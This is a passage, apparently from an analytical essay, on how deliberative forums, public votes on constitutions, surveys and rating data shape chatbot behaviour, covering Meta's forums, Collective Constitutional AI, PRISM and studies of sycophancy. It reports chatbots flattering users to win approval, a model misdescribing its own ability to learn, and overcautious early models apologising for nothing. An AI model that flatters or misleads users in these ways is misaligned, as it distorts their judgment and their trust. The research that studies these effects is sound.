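(33.6 × 1 + 27.2 × 2 + 30.4 × 3 + 5.5 × 4 + 3.3 × 5) / 100 = 2.18

The same calculation works for the other three countries, so someone with no opinion seems to have counted as wanting even less notice than someone who answered "never". Two of the thirty significant results, one Spanish and one American, come from this score.

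### Fewer people without an opinion

Participants were much less likely to answer "don't know" after the forum than before, which can make a summary of the results misleading. German participants, for example, answered as follows when asked whether a chatbot with an entertaining character should be able to say things some people find offensive.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 37.5% | 44.8% |
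| In the middle | 15.5% | 13.6% |
| Disagree | 33.7% | 36.6% |
| Don't know | 13.3% | 5.0% |

Support for edgy chatbots rose by about seven points and opposition by about three, so Meta and a critic could each truthfully claim that deliberation had increased support for their side. The average rating hardly moved (4.88 to 4.86). The main change was that the share of people without an opinion fell by eight points.

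If people who had never thought about a question leave the forum with a view on it, deliberation has done part of what Fishkin wants from it, so this is more than an artifact. Slovic would add that they probably built that view during the weekend. But the published figures don't show how many people in the control group stopped answering "don't know" the second time, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the forum.

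The shift on silent memory was different. Among Americans, opposition rose by 16.1 points, while "don't know" fell by only 6.5. Even if all of those undecided people had joined the opposition, more than nine points of the increase must have come from people who started out in favor or in the middle.

### Users and non-users

Chang and colleagues found that chatbot users and non-users at the forum had broadly similar opinions, though non-users were more cautious. In all four countries, users were more in favor of letting chatbots draw on past conversations. The gaps between the two groups generally narrowed over the weekend. In Spain, the gap on past conversations narrowed largely because non-users became more supportive.

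American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance, and to using them for help in relationships with other people. Deliberation shifted Americans' opinions by less than 20 points on every question. On these questions, a company trying to understand why its ratings and a forum disagree would learn more from who answered than from whether they had deliberated.

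Age may explain some of that gap. Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favorable than older people on nearly the same questions, and they may also have been more likely to use chatbots. The most dramatic change of the weekend was among Brazilians aged 18 to 24. They had supported silent memory more than any other age group in their country, but their support fell by about 30 points. The group had only about 50 people, so the exact figure is unreliable.

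### What the later forums add

Meta and Stanford held the next forum, on AI agents, in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Chang and colleagues (2025) report a control group of 1,033. The agenda was half as long as the previous forum's, with 19 proposals.

Several findings resemble those of 2023. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred having users actively choose what an agent remembers over a default setting or a single request for permission. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making this clear to the user. They also found an agent's help with a relationship more acceptable if the other person knew about it.

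The summaries differ slightly on how much participants' support for chatbot memory depended on safeguards. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember conversations "as long as" there is transparency and user control. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they supported such agents "especially if" these are in place, which suggests that many would accept memory without them. Neither summary gives the ratings that would show which is right.

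In *Deliberating AI in India*, Serban reports that approval rose most, by 17.9%, for letting users select and update what an agent remembers. Support fell for agents that act on their own without being transparent about it. This fits the 2023 pattern, but Serban doesn't say how opinions changed in the Indian control group. The rise could shrink a good deal once that change is subtracted, as the fall in American support for silent memory did.

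After deliberating in the 2023 forum, more people in all four countries agreed that chatbots will make people feel less lonely, although the increase in Brazil was negligible. In the 2024 forum, agreement with that statement fell after deliberation, as Stanford CDDRL notes. The countries and the technology had both changed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the reversal.

The lab ran two forums in November 2025. The first, the Industry-Wide Forum on agents, had 503 participants in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Stanford CDDRL reports that outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing. Having several sponsors makes it harder for any one to tilt the agenda toward its own product, though all six presumably want people to use agents.

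Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but were more open to these if the user had to approve the agent's actions first. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they liked agents adapted to their culture, provided the agent asks about it and doesn't guess from location or language. Both summaries give only participants' final opinions, without their ratings from before deliberation. A company can use these opinions as deliberated judgments, but they don't show that deliberation made any difference. The 2023 results suggest caution, because people already preferred the versions with safeguards before they had discussed anything.

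The other forum, on AI glasses and other wearables, had 550 participants in the same two countries. The lab has published detailed results for the 319 Americans. Three of the proposals closely resembled silent memory.

| AI glasses should… | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| always process the surroundings and decide alone when to capture something | 3.12 | 2.35 | −0.76 |
| work out what to capture, but ask permission first | 5.57 | 5.61 | +0.04 |
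| capture only when the user directs them to | 7.95 | 8.59 | +0.64 |

The first and third changes were significant and, as in 2023, moved toward user control. Opposition to glasses that start recording on their own rose by 18 points, to 72.7%, mostly as the undecided and middle groups shrank. Support fell by only about two points. In 2023, by contrast, support for silent memory fell by nearly ten points among Americans.

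The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the wearables forum compares participants and controls only on their answers before the event, so it does not show how much more participants changed than controls did. If American controls had drifted by 0.37 points, as they did on silent memory two years earlier, subtracting that drift would cut the 0.76-point fall by about half.

Deliberation in this forum again moved people toward rules on some questions and toward freedom on others. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Support for letting people decide for themselves at home rose from 70.3% to 83.5%. In public places, participants mostly wanted people to decide for themselves, yet opposition to having no rules at all rose from 47.9% to 64.5%. They may have meant that people should follow social norms, which the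 proposal mentioned, or they may have agreed with two proposals that are hard to reconcile.

The same report gives the share of participants in three years of forums who think AI has a positive impact on their lives. This share rose during the event in all ten samples from the nine countries, with increases ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Among Americans it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025, which was still below the 2023 starting level.

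The 2023 participants came to think better of AI over the same weekend that they turned against silent memory, a practice that could be convenient for the company paying for the event. A sponsor might be tempted to hold forums just to improve people's opinion of AI, but this result counts against a simple version of the suspicion that such goodwill also raises ratings of the sponsor's proposals.

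Stanford has announced a 2026 Industry-Wide Forum with more companies and a wider agenda, but its results had not appeared by mid-2026. Meta's list of forums, updated in June 2026, ends with the two held in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for a July 2026 symposium, also lists no later industry forum.

### What none of the forums measured

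The forums' organizers asked participants whether they had used a chatbot and how many hours a day they spent with one. Reported use went up. In Turkey, for instance, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% during the 2024 forum. But the organizers didn't record how participants behaved as users, such as how they rated a chatbot's answers or whether those who opposed silent memory switched memory off at home. Americans who voted against silent memory may still have given personalized answers a thumbs-up.

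Participants also judged some practices they had never experienced. Many of the 2023 participants had never used a chatbot when they first answered, and according to the wearables report, firsthand experience would help people grasp what such devices can do. The forums did not give participants a month to live with a chatbot's memory, for example. Someone who had done so might rate it higher because it is useful, or lower because it once brought up something painful.

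The knowledge questions don't show whether people learned the facts that mattered for silent memory. The five questions in 2023 covered subjects such as how chatbots work and what it means when they "hallucinate" (make things up), but none covered what a chatbot stores about its users. Scores mostly rose. The share of Germans who knew what a hallucination is went from 39.5% to 60.0%. Brazilians learned the least on these questions overall, and their opinion of silent memory changed the most.

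Researchers can't easily tell from what people said why they changed their minds. Chang and colleagues promised further reports on the participants' arguments, and Meta has supported outside researchers who analyze the data. But Goyal and colleagues, who worked with both the 2022 and the 2023 forums, could not cleanly match the transcripts to the survey questions, so they used these two forums only to study how opinions changed overall. Researchers still don't know whether Brazilians turned against silent memory because of an argument about consent, a story about a data leak or a few confident speakers.

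## What Collective Constitutional AI and similar exercises measured

In Meta's forums, participants rated proposals that the organizers had written. In their 2023 experiment, Anthropic and CIP instead let members of the public propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. These participants never discussed the rules with one another, so their votes are survey opinions, although Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the exercise "an online deliberation process".

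### How votes became a constitution

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude, and wanted to see what the public would write instead.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues didn't expect the filter to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed generative AI in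 the past month. Organizers of a Deliberative Poll would have tried to inform the people this filter excluded.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers began with 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should be obedient to the user", to show what a usable rule looks like. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that seems to be the number of votes per statement.)

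CIP's moderators cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and rules that training could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. They also removed statements about what the product can do rather than how it should behave. This criterion might have excluded a rule that a chatbot must tell people it keeps their conversations, since that rule is partly about how the company stores data.

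To decide which of the 275 had enough support, the researchers first looked for groups of people who voted alike. Polis places such people close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters, which in this case gave two groups. The published chart shows 708 people in group A and 386 in group B. (That is more than 1,002 in total, probably because the chart includes people whose answers the researchers later discarded.) For each statement s, they then multiplied the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

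GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

GAC (*group-aware consensus*) multiplies the agreement rates of the groups. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group.

Huang and colleagues chose that cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not because of any view about how much agreement a rule needs. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length.

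*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, notes that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares softens it, because a large group can't push through a statement that a smaller one rejects. But this protects only minorities that Polis detects as a group. If 5% of participants were blind and rejected one statement but otherwise voted like everyone else, their votes would barely lower its score.

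Finally, the researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. Anthropic isn't sure merging statements was right, since keeping the duplicates might have better preserved the majority's opinions.

### What people approved

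According to the researchers, about half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality, with principles such as being "as unbiased and objective as possible", and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a chatbot should do, whereas Anthropic's more often described what to avoid. It had no close equivalent to Anthropic's principles on medical advice or suitability for children.

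Some of the overlap between the public constitution and Anthropic's isn't independent. Seven of the 21 seed statements came from Anthropic's constitution, and five of those ended up in the public one, alone or merged with similar statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives a principle about freedom, equality and fair treatment as an example of the overlap, but the researchers had supplied it themselves. People voted for it, so the agreement is real, but it doesn't show that the public would have come up with the same rule.

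Huang and colleagues also found little polarization. They scored each statement as

PI = 1 − |share who agreed − share who disagreed|

so that 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 80% agree, 5% disagree and 15% pass. They suggest that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides.

I doubt the votes support that much optimism.

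Few people would vote against a chatbot being respectful, and disagreement tends to start when respect conflicts with something else they value. Most of the statements that forced a choice between values were left out. The researchers excluded one that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them.

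The approved principles leave a lot unresolved, including silent memory. One calls for the response that "least invades privacy", and another for the one that is "more convenient". A recipe without almonds is more convenient for the user with the nut allergy, but the chatbot can only offer it unprompted by using what she said in March. Participants voted on each principle separately and never said which should take priority, so the model has to resolve the conflict.

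### What changed in the trained model

In Constitutional AI, a grader model picks whichever of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle. Training on many of these choices teaches the chatbot which kinds of response to give. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the prompts and the number of training steps. Both models were small by the standards of 2023.

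| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, judged by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, judged by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, the system chess players use, with an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, set at zero. A gap of 22 points means that people would pick the higher-scoring model with a probability of

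1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

so the difference in harmlessness is slight. Huang and colleagues call it only just significant, and Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference at all.

The clearest difference was on a test of social bias called BBQ, which uses questions that the given context doesn't answer to check whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories. Huang and colleagues connect the comparatively large improvement for disability to the principles on accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. With only one model trained on each constitution, it's hard to say how much the gap would vary across training runs.

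None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025), which later reviewed the field, found that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues do give examples, chosen to show differences between the models. In one, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote a very scary story about death when asked, while the public model refused. The public constitution includes a principle to choose the "least scary" response. People who voted for that principle may have been thinking of menacing robots rather than ghost stories, but they never saw what effect it would have.

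Another principle favored responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter with more data. The other model correctly said it doesn't learn from new experiences. A rule that sounded sensible to voters seems to have made the chatbot misleading about itself, even though several other principles in the same constitution call for honesty.

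Developers' technical choices also mattered more than Anthropic had expected. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness training data, a decision the public had no say in.

### Why the votes can't show an effect of deliberation

Polis voters had a little of what a forum offers, since they could open an FAQ page and saw rules that other people had written. But they read no balanced briefing, and they couldn't ask a statement's author what it meant or explain their objections to it. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion between participants could "yield a more reflective public voice".

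Participants also voted only once on each statement, so there is no change in opinion to measure. If 90% agreed that a chatbot should respect privacy, the result would not show whether they had thought about it for years or for two seconds.

These votes aren't reactive signals either, so comparing them with reactive ones can reveal differences that deliberation didn't cause. For example, if ratings of individual responses rewarded flattery while Polis voters favored honesty, deliberation couldn't explain the gap, because nobody had deliberated.

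Meta's 2023 forum suggests that most of the constitution would have survived discussion. Few average ratings at the forum switched between support and opposition, and a principle that 85% of both groups already accept could lose a lot of support and still keep a majority. Discussion might have mattered more for the contested statements that the consensus score excluded. It might also have produced exceptions, such as one for ghost stories.

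Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether discussion changes how people vote. They could have everyone vote on the same statements, randomly assign half the participants to discuss those statements in small groups, and then have everyone vote again. They would need to interpret the consensus score carefully, because it depends on how Polis divides people into opinion groups. If discussion changed those opinion groups, a statement's score could change even if total support for it stayed the same.

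### Reasons without discussion

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey asked for more thought, but people still worked alone. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

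Participants judged responses without reading OpenAI's rules, so the 80% doesn't measure public approval of those rules. The model had to infer what the Spec implied for each response. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, which could have brought its rankings closer to people's. OpenAI also didn't go back to the participants to check the rule changes it drew from their answers.

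After ranking the responses, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for Islamic context. Participants couldn't argue about this because, as Hitzig and colleagues explain, nobody saw the criteria others wrote. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, but a shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, so it can lose a disagreement much as the public constitution did.

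The survey can show which reasons people give for preferring a response. Those reasons may not have driven the ranking, since people wrote them afterwards and, as Slovic's work suggests, may have looked for a justification. They also predict individual preferences only weakly, partly because people disagree with each other. In a follow-up with 982 people, a score based on the criteria picked the response a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score was better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order.

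OpenAI says that participants in its survey judged each behavior without weighing tradeoffs, and that it needs methods with more context and more time for deliberation. This fairly describes how its survey differs from a minipublic.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) uses the word "deliberation" more freely. Its *How the World Lives with AI* applies the word to the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. Participants answer questions through an AI-supported interface that also collects their reasons. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an eighth round, about sharing the wealth that AI creates. Repeated rounds can show how public opinion differs between countries or changes over the years. But the published findings are percentages from people's answers, with no comparison of the same people before and after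 deliberating.

The surveys show how much an answer can depend on whom the question is about. Of those surveyed, 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, while 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Two-thirds used AI for emotional support at least once a month, yet 73.1% supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to it. If a company compared its adult users' enthusiasm for companions with a deliberative forum's rules for children, it might credit deliberation with caution that people already had before deliberating.

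Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes using the dialogues as "ground truth" for testing how well models predict different groups' answers. A model that did well on this test would be good at predicting survey opinions, but could still be wrong about what those people would think after a weekend of discussion.

### An interview with a chatbot

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticize the Polis statements as too vague to guide a model. Their examples include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can both vote for the second statement while wanting the AI to do opposite things.

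Their alternative starts from a specific situation, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot for advice about an abortion. A second chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in a good reply. If someone answers with a slogan like "pro-choice", it asks about meaningful choices the person has made and what they paid attention to. The interviewer then turns the answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to pay attention to. One criterion from the study was whether the advisor can encourage the girl to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda".

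Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation. Klingefjord and colleagues count value A as wiser than value B if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, perhaps because A captures what was important about B or balances it with something else. Each judgment links two cards in what they call a *moral graph*:

(situation, value B, value A), where A is the wiser

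A value ranks at the top if many people judge it wiser than others, even if few people started with it. The consensus score on Polis is instead highest for statements that nearly everyone already accepts. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging people's values would ignore that people learn. They report that values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top.

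"What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?" tested a process for building a moral graph of participants' values with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive prompts. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Participants also said they better understood what was important to them. These are encouraging signs that people would accept the result, but the Finnish minipublics showed that people are poor judges of whether their views have changed.

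The interview involves more reflection than voting on a one-line rule, and the comparisons expose people to other participants' values, but only the chatbot responds to what they say. The method is also designed to steer people away from slogans, so the absence of slogans from the graph doesn't show that people gave them up after thinking. Slovic would probably say the interviewer helps build the values it records, since it chooses the questions and writes the card. A stronger test would have different interviewers question similar people and check whether the same values ranked highest.

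### Discussion in small groups

Of these exercises, only STELA had participants talk to each other. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight video focus groups that Google DeepMind ran between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants came from four communities in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers chose these communities because of their history of marginalization, so the participants weren't meant to represent the whole public.

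Before meeting, participants rated several sample chatbot conversations on a seven-point scale, from not appropriate to fully appropriate, and gave their reasons. Each group then spent 90 minutes with a professional moderator, or at most about 15 minutes per conversation. After discussing each conversation, participants privately rated it again.

In one sample, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot decides that five years as a software engineer mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. The researchers turned comments like this into 38 general rules, and outside experts checked whether the wording matched what participants had said. The discussion recorded what was wrong with the scholarship answer and what would have been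 better, which a thumbs-down would not have done.

STELA comes closest to measuring how discussion changes people's ratings of individual responses, because it collected ratings both before and after. But Bergman and colleagues wanted to learn which harms participants saw and how participants' rules differed from developers', not how much the ratings changed. The study also had no control group.

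The STELA rules resemble the public constitution in calling for impartiality. Ten of the 38 did so, while Bergman and colleagues found no such rule in Claude's constitution. The Polis voters had also put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic did, and they voted without discussion. This difference between the public and the developers may therefore come from asking different people rather than from deliberation. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the STELA researchers chose sample conversations that touched on stereotypes about the participants' own communities, and people discussing those were likely to ask for fairness anyway.

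## What ratings, usage data and complaints reward in chatbots

Forums, polls and votes on principles record what people say they want from a chatbot. Companies can also see what people reward, from the answers users rate highly, the conversations they continue and the changes they complain about. These reactions don't all favor the same things.

### Length, lists and refusals

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains stated priorities and ratings from the same people. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much it mattered to them that a chatbot be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 of these ratings, given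 by 1,396 people to 21 models.

They computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities on the sliders. For "factual and informative", for instance, they counted numbers and capitalized words. The other five, such as length, matched nothing in the survey. They then estimated

rating = conversation average + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + model + position + error

where each x is the amount of a feature in standard deviations, and its β is the number of rating points that go with one standard deviation more. The conversation average means that the estimate compares only answers to the same message. The next two terms adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

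| Feature of the answer | Stand-in for a surveyed quality? | Rating points (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes (helpfulness) | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes (good writing) | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes (safety) | +0.05 |

The five features that nobody had asked about predicted ratings at least as well as the seven stand-ins. The model and position terms alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, and adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%.

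This could suggest that people say they want facts and then reward padding, but another of Chen and colleagues' results counts against that reading. They tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more, by letting each weight depend on the person:

weight = β + γ × S

Here S is how far the person put that quality above their other priorities. With the text stand-ins, γ averaged 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues then replaced them with *other* participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, and γ averaged 0.93. People who especially valued safety, for example, tended to favor models that others found safe. When the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities, the average fell to about zero, so people weren't just favoring models that were good at everything.

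Much of the apparent gap between words and ratings therefore came from crude measurement, since counting capital letters doesn't reveal whether an answer is true. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so they may have used length, among other cues, to judge the qualities they cared about. A longer answer can contain more information, but a developer who trains on these ratings could also raise them with answers that are longer and no better informed.

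The PRISM models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so people may have been rewarding three sentences over one. Their ratings are weak evidence of whether they would want three pages. In written comments, people also asked for longer or more detailed answers more often than for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, whereas people's slider settings didn't predict that weight. A company would learn more about how long its answers should be by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

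### What training on ratings produces

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 of the PRISM participants. The researchers had used the 2023 ratings to train two versions of a small open model. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned something about each individual. Participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a version whose instructions included a description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

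People liked the versions trained on ratings more than the original, rating the pooled version 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale and the individual version 5.8 points higher. The trained versions also wrote longer answers. On scales from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored them 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 for acting like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.46 for being specific.

Participants rewarded specificity, sycophancy and friendliness. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for friendliness. Although participants rewarded specificity more than sycophancy, a model trained on their ratings picked up both.

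The version with a description of the user is relevant to chatbot memory because its instructions included details such as age and employment and, for some participants, a summary of their earlier conversations. People rated it 3.6 points below the original. It also wrote the shortest answers, and after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, it was no longer significantly less likely to be a participant's first choice. A company that ignored length could misread such ratings as opposition to using personal information, or as support for it if memory made a chatbot's answers longer.

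### The same person on another day

Some people would score the same answer differently if they rated it again a week later. Few datasets show how many, because developers seldom ask the same person to rate an answer twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for accidental repeats. They found one participant who had typed "Hello" three times, received the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

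How common this is remains unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, or about 20%. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs. For both to be true, the inconsistent fifth would have to differ by an average of at least

(23.7 − 0.8 × 15) / 0.2 = 58.5 points

That is possible, but when the researchers examined 44 exact repeats from this inconsistent group, the average difference was only about 35. We can't estimate a rate from those 44 either, because they were picked for being inconsistent. And since PRISM participants usually saw several answers at once, a plain greeting could deserve a low score next to a livelier one and a high score next to a broken one.

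*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, though not on chatbots. Participants were repeatedly asked which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and each session included the same six cases among others. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the case. People were most consistent when nearly everything favored one patient. If chatbot ratings follow the same pattern, people will be more consistent about a recipe that omits the flour than about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. We would expect this if, as Slovic argues, people construct their preferences as they answer.

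In PRISM-X, participants scored and ranked the same four chatbots in one sitting, and the top-scored chatbot matched the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. This shows how often two ways of asking agree, but not whether preferences change over time. Participants' general wishes seemed more stable. When they were shown the description of an ideal chatbot that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, people may be reluctant to reject what they wrote themselves, and nearly half chose to edit their descriptions.

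For a company with millions of ratings, random inconsistency matters less than a consistent bias. Suppose a single rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average of a million ratings then varies by only

30 / √1,000,000 = 0.03 points

But if people reliably give longer answers five points more, the millionth rating contains that bias just as the first did.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency isn't always random either. In a second dataset, raters judged how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, and the less consistent half rated them about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Averaging the ratings won't remove this difference. The difference also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who calls everything harmful is consistent too.

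### Flattery

Sycophancy is a more serious bias than length because it can affect what people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them in detail.

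In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, those with the endorsing chatbot were afterwards about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

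A company that looked only at the ratings would conclude that the endorsing chatbot gave better advice. The other person in the quarrel might disagree, but doesn't get to rate the chatbot. It is harder to say whether the advice made people's judgment worse. In the other experiment, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had already judged to be in the wrong, so feeling more in the right at least went against the majority's view. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right about theirs.

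People also choose flattery when they can compare it with something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. The people who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices would tend to follow the majority's taste, even with the nearly half of people who picked a different chatbot.

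More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable and one to be very agreeable, while the default version was given only the task. In the first test, a simulated user pushed each version toward a wrong answer on factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the very agreeable version with 8.7%.

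Then 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions. They rated the accurate one lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. But the two agreeable versions scored no higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already quite agreeable. In a separate test, the default sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. Ratings might therefore push a model toward flattery only up to a point.

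Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed, and the four-day workweek has no correct answer, so the results don't show that these users preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, not just its willingness to disagree. Users may have disliked how it disagreed, in which case a more tactful version could keep its accuracy and regain their approval.

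People can recognize flattery when asked about it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, which would put the average score for the flattering chatbots above about 99% of the scores for the others. A user who gives a thumbs-up may still have noticed the flattery, because the button only lets her show whether she liked the answer. She might give the same answer a worse mark if the company asked "Was this answer too agreeable?", even without any briefing or discussion.

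The effect of sycophancy on judgment also depends on how strong it is. The default chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it favored what the person was already inclined to do, but talking to it still made people's choices less polarized. A more sycophantic version, with a gap of 58.7 points, had no significant effect. Evidently, a somewhat biased adviser can still tell people things they hadn't thought of. In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. But the accurate version left people less sure of their view in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default.

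### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval of flattery helped lead OpenAI to release a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update did well on standard tests before its release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

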